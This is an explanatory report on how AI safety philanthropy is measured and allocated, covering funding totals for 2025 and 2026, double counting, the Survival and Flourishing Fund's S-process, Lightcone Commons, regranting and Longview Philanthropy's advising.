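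Biosecurity funding is harder to separate from AI safety funding, because advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. One test is whether a project would be just as useful if AI stopped improving. By that test, a study of whether chatbots help amateurs make a pathogen counts as AI safety, but a stockpile of masks doesn't. Many grants pay for both kinds of work, including some of the 43 that Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund made in 2025. Somebody could read those 43 in a day or two and assign a share of each to AI. Until then, it is more honest to calculate the total both with and without them.

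AI companies' own safety teams may do as much research as many grantees, but the companies publish no budgets for them. Stephen McAleese, who compiled an overview of AI safety funding in 2023, estimated what DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture spent by multiplying their number of safety staff by twice the typical salary. This gave about $32 million a year in total, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He chose the multiplier after looking at the tax returns of two research non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. He had to guess the staff numbers, and assumed, for example, that 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees at the time worked on safety.

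That estimate is far too old to use. Company teams belong on a separate line anyway, because outside researchers cannot apply for the money that pays their salaries. Companies' grants to outsiders belong in the total, but they may partly consist of goods or services. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, has committed $5 million to safety research. According to Manifund, that sum includes the time of experts from Mercor's platform, so the cash portion could be much lower.

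### Choosing a stage and removing duplicates

It is usually most practical to count grants by the date the funder approved them, because most public lists record it. But a single long grant can distort a year's total. Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact counts entirely towards 2025, although it covers three years. Spreading it evenly would cut the 2025 total by about $17 million. Spreading every grant over its term would better show what the field has to spend each year, but many lists don't include grant lengths.

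This rule can't be applied throughout Manifund's table. Coefficient's row shows the full value of approved grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's shows recommendations, and the Long-Term Future Fund's shows payments. Longview's figure is for money "directed", meaning gifts Longview claims to have influenced, including those other people paid on its advice.

Double counting happens when money passes through more than one organisation. To measure how much the field receives, a survey should count each dollar once, when it reaches the people who will do the work. To measure how much the field depends on each donor, it should trace that dollar back to whoever gave it. In 2026, for example, Dustin Moskovitz gave $29 million on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. A survey of who chooses grants should list that money under the fund, but a survey of donors should list it under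 Moskovitz.

Claims about money that grantees later raised are especially easy to misuse. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start safety organisations and companies, reports $500 million in "follow-on funding". That is nearly as much as the total in Manifund's 2025 table, but it covers several years and is money that others gave to or invested in the projects Halcyon supported. Those funders may already have their own rows in the table, so adding Halcyon's figure could count the same money twice.

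Outsiders can't always correct for double counting. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon all contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's pooled research fund, but none of the amounts is public. Anyone who counts both the pooled fund and its backers should disclose that the total probably includes some of this money twice.

Endowments can cause a larger error. A survey that counted both the Future of Life Institute's 2021 cryptocurrency gift and the grants made from it would count the same money twice, in different years. McAleese avoided this problem by leaving the gift out of his yearly chart.

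### What each kind of source can show

A grant database is the best place to learn what a funder supports, but a tax return is better evidence that the funder paid out the money. The table lists the most trustworthy sources for AI safety grants first.

| Source | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's grant database | The recipient, size and purpose of each grant | Some grants appear late or never |
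| US tax return (Form 990) | What a charity paid out in a year | Often a year or more out of date |
| Audited accounts | Total spending, reserves and unpaid promises | Little detail about individual grants |
| Funder's public statement | Totals that no list contains | Often vague about causes and stages |
| Lobby register | Spending on lobbying, and sometimes who pays for it | Covers only organisations that lobby |
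| Job advertisement | Plans and recent totals | Meant to attract staff, and soon deleted |
| Outsider's estimate | Rough size of a funder that publishes nothing | Hard for anyone else to check |

Form 990 is the annual return that most US charities file with the tax authority and must make public. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury, and it lists most grants to US organisations. Private foundations file a version that lists all their grants. But a public charity can withhold its donors' names. Gifts from donor-advised funds also appear under the name of the charity that holds the account, so the return doesn't show whose money it was. An independent accountant checks audited accounts, but they often record a firm promise in full in the year the funder makes it, so they may not match that year's cash payments.

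Lobby registers are useful mainly for tracing the funding of advocacy groups. The European Union asks non-profits on its register to name their main sources of funding. An entry can still mislead, because it may list the past year's donors when an older gift covers most of the group's spending.

Grant databases are less complete than they look. The EA Funds database lacks about $4.9 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants and is slow to add new ones. In October 2026, Manifund found that the fund's recorded total for that year had risen from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks because EA Funds had added seven grants from the first quarter. EA Funds' payout chart showed $1.52 million for the same year. BlueDot's public list had 851 small grants when its website reported 1,181. An apparent drop in the latest year may therefore mean only that the funder hasn't updated its database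 yet.

Recipients can fill some of the gaps in what funders publish. Schmidt Sciences gave no date for its 21 newest safety projects, but Manifund worked out the date from announcements by two of the winners' universities, the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford, and so left the projects out of the 2025 figures.

Job advertisements are weak evidence, but for some funders they are the best available. The advertisement that gives Astralis's totals is now available only on another company's job board, and the only remaining evidence of Longview's 2026 target is an archived copy of a hiring page.

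Manifund's Trace database combines many of these sources. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post from August 2026, reports that Trace covered $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants. By November it covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. Most of the extra $700 million probably comes from older grants and new estimates rather than new giving, because Trace goes back many years and its compilers were still adding sources. *Announcing Trace* explains that the compilers included rough guesses, marked as such, because they thought these would be more useful than a blank.

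A user who wants only documented grants has to filter out these guesses. Trace lists $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but only 9% of that is in individual grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels and that some may be wrong. The same grant can also enter the database from a funder's list, a tax return and a recipient's website. Anyone adding up the database should check the largest entries by hand, since a few errors there affect the total more than hundreds among small grants.

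### How the surveys compare

McAleese's overview, Manifund's bulletin and a review by the European AI & Society Fund describe funding for AI work, but they address different questions.

| Survey | Scope | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2023, updated January 2025 | Research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential risk | Totals from grant databases, with estimates for companies and universities | About $80 million from the three main funders in 2023 |
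| Manifund, November 2026 | Funders of AI safety, including governance and training | Public lists, job advertisements, private conversations and estimates | About $566 million in 2025 |
| European AI & Society Fund, 2023 | European work on AI, rights, democracy and social justice | Survey of grantees, interviews with foundations and desk research | No total |

McAleese's definition excluded work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. His figures for 2023 were about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. For the last figure, he assumed two-thirds of the fund's grants were related to AI safety and removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund to avoid counting them twice.

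His estimates for other sources add about $65 million, roughly half of it from company safety teams. But the $65 million includes two $10 million funds, one from OpenAI and one from the Frontier Model Forum, both announced in the last three months of 2023. Little of that money can have reached researchers before the end of the year. The 2025 update added a full year of data for 2024 but kept the original estimate for company teams.

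The sevenfold difference between the surveys' totals for 2023 and 2025 overstates the growth in funding, because Manifund includes several funders that McAleese didn't and counts Coefficient's Opportunities Fund. A fairer comparison takes McAleese's three funders and only Coefficient's main AI list. Together they gave about $360 million in 2025, four and a half times as much as in 2023. This comparison still assumes that Coefficient defined its AI programme the same way in both years.

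The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and gives it to civil society groups. Its report *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) draws on a survey of the groups it supported, staff research on 32 foundations and similar organisations, and Julia Reinhardt's interviews with another 11 foundations. The grantees named 41 foundations that already funded them. Two-thirds of the grantees had support from at least one of the fund's partners, and many relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, the Bosch foundation and Luminate for basic running costs.

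Hardly any of these funders appear in Manifund's bulletin. Few of the European foundations had a programme with AI in its name, and most supported the work through programmes on democracy or human rights. A search for AI safety funders would therefore miss them, though most of their grants would fail the scope test anyway. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* counts 17 funding partners and 60 supported organisations, up from 14 and 30 in 2023.

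The review is valuable because it covers what grantees said they needed, which a database can't show. But the survey was voluntary, and the European AI & Society Fund let grantees report their finances in any format, so the answers are hard to compare or add up. The review is also unreliable on organisations outside the fund's network. It described the Future of Life Institute as "largely funded" by Elon Musk's foundation two years after the institute had received a cryptocurrency gift many times larger than Musk's $10 million.

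*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* states that it took many figures at face value and asked more than five better-informed people for comments. It is therefore useful as a source of leads rather than as an independent check.

Counting people is one way to check whether a funding total is plausible. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2022. If each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the field would have cost about $120 million. McAleese's figures for 2023, including companies and universities, come to about $145 million. The totals are close enough that neither is likely to be wrong by a factor of ten, but the cost per person is an assumption, and a reader of the headcount pointed out that it probably missed dozens of organisations.

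### The total for 2025

The $566 million consists of $409 million from Coefficient Giving and $157 million from all other funders with a figure. The first three changes below are cumulative. Each of the last three is a separate alternative to the $597 million total.

| Change | Total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's table, unadjusted | $566M | 72% |
| Remove grants that the Tactical Opportunities Fund made through Manifund | $564M | 72% |
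| Then add the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum's fund | $577M | 71% |
| Then add a rough $20M for Astralis | $597M | 69% |
| Alternative: leave out Coefficient's Opportunities Fund | $512M | 63% |
| Alternative: treat all of Longview's money as already counted | $537M | 76% |
| Alternative: use Longview's total for all causes | $612M | 67% |

Counting re-granted money twice adds little to the total. The Tactical Opportunities Fund paid $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, so that sum appears in both rows. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot was much larger, but almost none of it was counted twice because BlueDot had hardly begun making grants in 2025.

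Funders missing from the table affect the total a little more. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund gave about $5 million. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, so Astralis counts as zero in a simple sum. Astralis spent about $30 million in its first 18 months. If it spent at a steady rate and was active throughout 2025, its 2025 figure would be about $20 million, but both assumptions may be wrong.

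Founders Pledge is missing too. The bulletin has no entry for it, and Trace doesn't list it as a source. The total should include only the gifts its members have made to AI safety work, not the much larger sums they have promised. Each extra $9 million or so from Founders Pledge, or from any other missing funder, would lower Coefficient's share by about one percentage point.

Money counted as "directed" creates the largest uncertainty outside Coefficient's own figures. Longview says it directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Money its donors paid directly to grantees is new, but any they gave through other funds in the table is already counted and should be subtracted. The 76% in the table is an upper limit because it is based on the very unlikely assumption that the whole sum was a duplicate. Longview's other figure, more than $75 million, covers all its causes and would overstate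 its giving to AI safety.

Coefficient's figure could be too high or too low. Leaving out the Opportunities Fund lowers Coefficient's share to 63%, although some of that fund's grants surely belong in the count. If unpublished grants explain the $27 million gap between Coefficient's list of AI grants and the total it reports, its share rises by about one point.

A reasonable estimate for 2025 is therefore about $600 million, with Coefficient providing roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of it. That Coefficient supplied most of the money is much more certain than either number. Even without the Opportunities Fund, its share would fall to half only if the missing funders gave about $137 million more. Adding $100 million for Humanity AI, nearly all of it outside AI safety, would still leave Coefficient with 53%.

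This is the share of funding that Coefficient decided on. The share that came from Moskovitz and Tuna is probably smaller, because other donors gave about $200 million through Coefficient in 2025. The couple's share was about 69% if none of that money went to AI safety, and about 35% in the unlikely case that all of it did.

### The projections for 2026

Manifund's 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's $1 billion is 54% of that. Coefficient's share is down from 72%, which suggests that the field is becoming less concentrated, but the drop depends heavily on targets that other funders may not meet.

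More cautious figures are available for four of these funders. Longview and Macroscopic might give only as much as they did in 2025, when Longview gave about $75 million across all causes and Macroscopic gave an estimated $30 million. Astralis might stop at the roughly $60 million it had raised by August, and the OpenAI Foundation at the $130 million of grants it was finalising in June. With these figures, the total falls to about $1.5 billion and Coefficient's share rises to 67%, close to its 2025 share.

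Double counting is a smaller problem. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million that could appear in both funders' rows. About $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient's money also pays for some of BlueDot's $11 million in grants. Astralis's homepage quotes Jan Beckers, who finances the GTR AI Safety Fund, so he may also be a donor to Astralis. Even if all the money in the three cases with known amounts were counted twice, correcting for it would lower the total by only about $23 million, a little over 1%.

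Some projections may be too low. Manifund estimated BlueDot's giving by assuming the last two months of the year would match the average of the first ten. But BlueDot gave $1.18 million in the 17 days to 1 November. At that rate, its total for the year would exceed $13 million.

By 1 November, grants traceable to a published list or announcement came to about $610 million, a third of the projected total. About $527 million of that came from Coefficient, including three large grants missing from its public lists. Most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with smaller amounts from BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. These grants alone would put Coefficient's share at 87%, which is almost certainly too high because Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation had published few or none of their grants for the year.

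## How funders choose which projects to support

Salaried staff decide where most AI safety money goes, because Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, works this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of part-time evaluators how much they value each applicant and uses software to turn their answers into grants. Manifund and several other funders let individual regrantors approve grants on their own.

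| Method | Who can stop a grant | Time to a decision | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigate | Senior staff or the donor | From days for small grants to three months | One mistaken view affects the whole budget |
| Panel and software | The donor or the organiser, but no single evaluator | About five months at the Survival and Flourishing Fund | One enthusiast funds a weak project, or evaluators misstate their views |
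| Regrantor | The organisation that holds the money | Sometimes within a week | Favouring friends, or missing what others know |

Staff can question an applicant's colleagues, compare similar proposals and follow a grantee for years. But they also apply the same views to every proposal, so if they underrate public campaigning, for example, every campaign group that applies will suffer. A donor's own limits have a similar effect. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, points out that Good Ventures leaves some good projects unfunded. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to support those projects instead of ones it already funds.

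### The S-process

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, the S-process. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and donors can change their answers in an app and see how the grants would change. A round has five steps:

1. An organisation fills in an application form, which also requests a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that one person can approve. It nearly always needs to win one to enter the round, though an evaluator can occasionally add an application directly. Independent researchers need a charity to receive the money for them.
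2. Evaluators skim the applications and investigate the ones that interest them. For each of these, they draw a curve showing how much good every further dollar would do. The curve falls to zero at the point where the applicant could no longer make good use of more money. Evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The software simulates how each evaluator would spend a budget, choosing whatever that evaluator values most at each point. It takes account of money that an applicant would already receive from other evaluators.
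4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value letting each one direct a further dollar. These curves determine how much influence each evaluator has.
5. The donor makes final adjustments, and the fund publishes its recommendations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, donors always have the final say on whether to follow them.

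This example is invented and much simpler than a real round. A donor has $1 million and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. Each scores the value of an applicant's first dollar out of 10, and the value of further dollars falls in a straight line to zero.

| Applicant | Ana's first-dollar score | Ana's curve reaches zero at | Ben's first-dollar score | Ben's curve reaches zero at | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
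| Research lab | 10 | $1 million | 6 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Training course | 6 | $600,000 | 0 | – | $100,000 |
| Policy group | 0 | – | 8 | $800,000 | $400,000 |

The donor values the first dollar equally whether Ana or Ben directs it, but trusts Ana with larger sums. The donor sees no value in Ana directing more than $1.2 million or Ben directing more than $800,000. The software divides the money so that the last dollar each evaluator directs is worth the same to the donor, which gives Ana $600,000 and Ben $400,000.

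Ana gives her first $400,000 to the lab. At that point another dollar for the lab is worth 6 to her, the same as the first dollar for the course, so she splits her remaining $200,000 equally between the two. Ben likes the lab too, but once it has Ana's $500,000, another dollar there is worth only 1 to him, so he gives everything to the policy group, where even his last dollar is worth 4.

Ana thinks the policy group should get nothing, but she can't veto Ben's choice. She can only try to persuade him or the donor. The main attraction of the S-process is that an unusual project needs one strong supporter rather than a majority. This is also its main risk, because a project that most of the panel has good reason to dislike can still get money.

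If the software had used a simple average of the two evaluators' curves, the policy group would have received $320,000, the lab $560,000 and the course $120,000. The fund gives this kind of compromise some weight by adding a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of all the real evaluators' curves, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

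In real rounds, the fund divides the panel into three tracks. The Main Track has six evaluators, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks have three each. The Freedom Track is meant to focus on preventing concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track focuses on using AI to help disadvantaged people. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI. The Freedom Track's evaluators accounted for $1.561 million of that and the Main Track's for the other $46,000.

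Most of the institute's money, about $1.39 million, was a matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only as outside donations came in. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended that year. Applicants who agreed to them got a boost in the software, because a matched grant should bring in other donations.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

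The 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million, more than twice the top of the organisers' estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor only partly explains the difference, because Tallinn's share alone was above the estimate. According to the fund's announcements, every main round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its estimate, so applicants should not treat the estimate as a ceiling.

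The track budgets were even less accurate. The organisers expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but by Manifund's account it directed $31.22 million, nearly half the total. The six Main Track evaluators directed $13.49 million between them. Evaluators can recommend any application in the round, so a track's name is a poor guide to what they support. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but all the applications aimed at freedom received only $11.82 million from the entire panel.

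The most serious problems in 2026 were about who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the rounds, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and angered some evaluators. SFC had also declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended.

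Some of the confusion came from a new panel of nine outside organisations. SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. SFC initially told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, but its opinions were never meant to be binding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) attributes the mistake to confusion within SFC, for which Ashkie takes responsibility.

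SFC usually tells evaluators how many organisations were for or against a grant, but not how each one voted. Only four of the nine organisations have agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Confidentiality makes it easier to criticise a proposal honestly, but it means a rejected applicant can't tell whether a competitor argued against the grant. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI becomes more disruptive, because it thinks more grants will then carry serious risks.

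Evaluators also had practical complaints. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes software that sometimes lost notes and work that took far longer than the promised 30 hours. The evaluator who wrote it thinks they never read an application in full, and says colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Their most important criticism is that some evaluators didn't understand what their own curves implied. One colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised the limit for some applicants after the writer objected.

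A mistake like this can move a lot of money. In the invented example, if Ana carelessly draws her curve for the lab so that it reaches zero at $400,000 rather than $1 million, the lab gets about $286,000 instead of $500,000, even though she still thinks its first dollar is the best use of money. The difference goes to the training course, although her opinion of the course hasn't changed.

The critic also thinks evaluators give too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money will last and whether Good Ventures would pay for the work anyway. Evaluators change from round to round, so nobody is responsible for following an applicant over several years. Even so, the critic guesses that the fund's grants do more than half as much good as a better system could with the same budget.

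SFC replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 applications and could divide up the investigations. It found four cases of lost or shortened notes in the critic's records and offered to help restore them. It defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless proposals. It did not dispute that decisions take five months or that some evaluators had drawn misleading curves. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the criticism, but thought the $1.7 million limit might have been their own and had made more sense in context.

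### Speculation Grants

Speculation Grants exist partly because the main round is slow. The fund started them in 2022 with about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, and a combined budget of about $4 million. The number of Speculators has since doubled, and their budget has grown to roughly $20 million. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the application, though some approvals take much longer, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. In April and May 2026, Speculators approved more than $8 million.

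The fund later subtracts a Speculation Grant from the amount the panel recommends. If an organisation has received $50,000 and the panel recommends $200,000, the donor pays another $150,000. If the panel recommends $30,000, the organisation keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

The panel's opinion also affects how much the Speculator can give away next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls this arrangement "impact futures" in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), and illustrates it with a Speculator who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute. The panel later judges that the grant did as much good as $33,000 put to the best use in the round. Tallinn sets the total available for refilling Speculators' budgets. In the example, he chooses three times the combined value the panel assigned to all Speculators' grants, so this Speculator gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000.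 If the Speculator also serves on the panel, the software ignores their opinion of the grant.

This system gives more money to people whose choices the panel likes. It should discourage careless grants and favours to friends, but it also gives Speculators a reason to imitate the panel. A Speculator who backs an unpopular idea will probably lose budget, even if the idea succeeds years later.

The 2025 results suggest that Speculators and the panel often agree. Organisations on the final list had received about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants, and only $590,000 of that exceeded what the panel later recommended for them. But these figures leave out organisations that won a Speculation Grant and then got nothing from the panel, so they understate how often the two disagree.

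### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's Lightcone Commons keeps the evaluators and their curves but tries to make the process faster and more flexible. At launch it planned a round every three months. It now aims for one every month, which Habryka hopes will cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. The first round closed to applications on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October, and even that two-month wait would be much shorter than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

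Tallinn has funded a quicker process before. In 2023, *Launching Lightspeed Grants* promised answers within 14 days to applicants who chose the fastest option, and within 30 to 60 days to everyone else. The round had a budget of $5 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* includes $9.62 million of Lightspeed grants in its 2023 totals.

Donors have more choice in Lightcone Commons than the two donors in the older fund had in 2026. Lightcone Commons donors can follow whichever evaluators they trust, fund projects directly or bring in their own evaluators, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a 2026 post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants in both systems. Donors keep control of their money, and the organisers promise not to veto any recommendation. That promise addresses the main complaint about SFC's role in 2026, but it means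 donors must judge for themselves whether a controversial grant is too risky.

*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's launch post, also proposes to let applicants into a round without first winning a Speculation Grant. For urgent cases, invited "direct grantors" have budgets they can spend immediately without anyone else's approval. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first part of it repays the direct grantor. A direct grantor who supports a project the evaluators don't want to fund therefore risks not getting the money back.

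The standard fee is 5% on top of the grants, with 3% going to Lightcone Commons and 2% to the evaluators. The evaluators' share on the expected $45 million would be $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators. The actual amount will be lower because Lightcone Commons reduces its fees for very large donors and waived them on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution. Paying evaluators makes it easier to expect careful work, but linking their pay to the amount they recommend rewards them for persuading donors to spend more.

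A project rejected by one system can still get a grant from the other, but the two panels overlap. Five of the fifteen Lightcone Commons evaluators, including Mowshowitz and Habryka, are also on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of Speculators.

The first round had no published results as of 1 November 2026, so it is too early to say whether the evaluators choose better projects or make the same choices sooner. New applicants to the second round have until late November, three weeks before it closes in mid-December.

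### Regranting in public

Manifund publishes both proposals and grants, so other donors can see which regrantors supported a project before adding their own money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead lets Speculators remain anonymous and has a panel judge their grants afterwards. Publicity may expose a conflict of interest or a weak proposal, but only if someone reviews the published information.

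A regrantor who knows the applicant's work can decide in days, and may spot a good project before a larger funder does. But they may also favour people they know, or be unaware of something another funder knows, such as that a previous grant went badly. These risks are easier to accept for a small trial project than for a large organisation's yearly budget.

JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund works in a similar way. It made 28 grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, worth $2.77 million in total, or about $99,000 on average.

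Funders that decide quickly don't always give money out quickly. Manifund's Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, aims to decide within about a week. It launched in April 2026 with $500,000 but had given away only $140,000, in five grants, by late September.

Many public proposals also go unfunded even when reviewers like them. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but only 33 projects received money.

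## Longview Philanthropy and the advising of large donors

Public proposals suit donors who have time to read them, but people who give away millions of dollars a year often ask an adviser instead. Advisers' work ranges from helping donors decide what they want to achieve to finding charities and drawing up funding agreements with the donors' tax lawyers, according to Devex's *What is a philanthropic adviser*. When P150, a network of advisers to the very rich, asked its 423 members how much their clients gave in 2024, the answers totaled at least $60 billion, about 9% of all philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Advising Is a ‘Wild West’* (2025).

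Longview Philanthropy is a small, specialised adviser that starts from its own firm view of which problems matter most, and it concentrates on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. By contrast, Cari Tuna recalled in an interview with Stanford PACS that when she and Dustin Moskovitz started giving, most people told them to focus on their passions.

Longview advises donors and manages funds. If a donor approves one of its recommendations, the donor's own foundation can pay the grantee directly. If a donor gives to Longview's Frontier AI Fund, Longview's staff choose the grants. Longview is responsible for the grants its funds make, but it shares responsibility for the grants it recommends with donors who might have made them without its advice.

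### Who runs it and who pays for it

Natalie Cargill, a London barrister who had worked with the UN Human Rights Council, founded Longview in 2018. Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, now runs it. Manifund counted 37 staff on 1 November 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *About* lists ten people in the AI programme, four who work on nuclear weapons and nine who look after donors. Most of the others work in operations. Nobody on the page has a job title in biosecurity, although Longview still describes biosecurity as one of its three areas.

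The AI programme is young and grew from two grantmakers in early 2025 to six by the end of that year. Its staff now specialise in subjects such as preventing the theft of AI models, checking how data centres use their chips, and the possible welfare of AI systems.

Longview Philanthropy offers two levels of service. The full service is for people who give more than $1 million a year and might give much more. It can include private teaching, meetings with experts and other donors, a giving strategy, grant recommendations, and help with paperwork. In 2025 Longview added a lighter service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it. It includes an introductory call, a selection of the AI team's best recommendations, and access to the Frontier AI Fund.

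Donors pay nothing for either service. According to *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, other donors cover the running costs. They include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), five named individuals, and several unnamed foundations and philanthropists. One of the five, Justin Rockefeller, also sits on the board of Longview's US charity, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*.

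Longview does not charge for its advice, so it avoids the incentive created by a percentage fee like the one Lightcone Commons charges. But it still has to persuade its own backers that it is worth supporting, and directing a large amount of money helps it do that.

Open Philanthropy has been a major backer of Longview. By late 2025, it listed ten awards to Longview, some of them combining several grants, totaling $22.3 million, with about 90% for general running costs. The largest award, in October 2024, was $15.2 million according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)*, but the list now shows almost $16 million, so Open Philanthropy seems to have increased it. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* describes four earlier grants totaling about $4 million.

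The remaining $2.3 million went to specific projects, including $770,076 for AI policy work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and $500,000 for Longview's nuclear grantmaking. Another $595,426 paid for free research and teaching on effective giving, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Effective Giving Information Sharing*.

### How a recommendation becomes a grant

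Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes each stage in detail. Suppose a small research group wants $600,000 to develop a way to check what a data centre's chips are doing.

The invented group must first get onto Longview's longlist, which comes from its own researchers and a network of outside experts. Longview looks for problems that are important, neglected and open to quick progress, then for the parts of each problem where more money would help most. The group has a good chance because Longview already employs people who work on this subject. A group unknown to the network is much less likely to be listed. Longview sometimes runs open calls, but Manifund found none open on 1 November. Newcomers could also try BlueDot Impact, which offers to introduce winners of its Seed Grants to Longview.

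Longview's staff then work out what they would need to know to recommend the grant. They ask what its biggest effects would be, how good the people are, what similar work has achieved, why the project might fail and whether it could do harm. They also ask what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. For the invented group, they might find that Coefficient is already considering granting the full $600,000.

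In the second part of the investigation, staff settle the remaining questions, agree a final budget and write down predictions, such as a 60% chance that the group will demonstrate a working device within 18 months. Longview recommends the grant if at least two members of its team consider it exceptional.

This standard is stricter than the one for a Speculation Grant, which needs only one person's approval. It still lets two enthusiasts support something their colleagues doubt. But two people on the same team probably share many sources and assumptions, so the second opinion may add less than an outsider's would.

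Before deciding whether to make the grant, the donor receives a written report with the main reasons for it, the best case against it, the predictions and a plan for following the group's progress. The case against is particularly useful to a donor who doesn't know the field, because they may have nobody else to ask.

If the donor agrees, Longview checks how the group governs itself, whether it is properly registered and whether any major changes are coming. The money can then come from the donor's foundation, a donor-advised fund or one of Longview's own funds. The group signs a letter to confirm that the money has arrived and agrees to answer later questions.

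Longview keeps in touch with grantees after making a grant. At each check-in it asks whether the grant has made the world better, how the results compare with its expectations, and whether it should think differently about this kind of work. It also asks, "Would we make this grant again?" The answer may not match the outcome, because a good bet can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. If the grantee wants more money, Longview investigates again from the beginning.

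All this is Longview's own account of its method. The people who recommend a grant also seem to judge it later, and they may be reluctant to find that they were wrong. Written predictions make it harder to excuse a bad result to anyone who can read them.

### Longview's funds

| Fund | Who could give in late 2025 | Published total | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Fund | Donors of more than $100,000 | $20 million raised and $11.1 million paid by September 2025 | Private |
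| Digital Sentience Fund | Donors of more than $100,000 | None | Private |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Donors of more than $100,000 | None | Private |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Anyone | More than $3.5 million granted since August 2022 | Public |

The Frontier AI Fund started in December 2024 and paid 18 organisations in its first nine months, an average of about $617,000 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The money supports research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy. The fund still had about $8.9 million in September 2025, 45% of what it had raised. It promises to act on urgent opportunities and needs cash available to do so, so the balance is not necessarily a sign of slow grantmaking.

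The Emerging Challenges Fund was Longview's main offer to people who could not give $100,000. Longview ran it with Giving What We Can, which collected the donations. The fund was set up to support "effective, legible work" on extreme risks from new technologies, where "legible" meant that an ordinary donor could understand the case for a grant. In 2025, Longview made six grants from the fund, for AI policy work in the US and Europe, training for people going into government, talks between the US and China on AI and arms control, and tests of what AI systems can do.

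Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund took in $1.5 million in 2025 from 2,171 donors, about $690 each. Longview says that "more than 2,000 donors" have contributed since 2022. The 2,171 figure therefore probably includes donors from earlier years, since otherwise almost everyone who ever gave would have done so in 2025.

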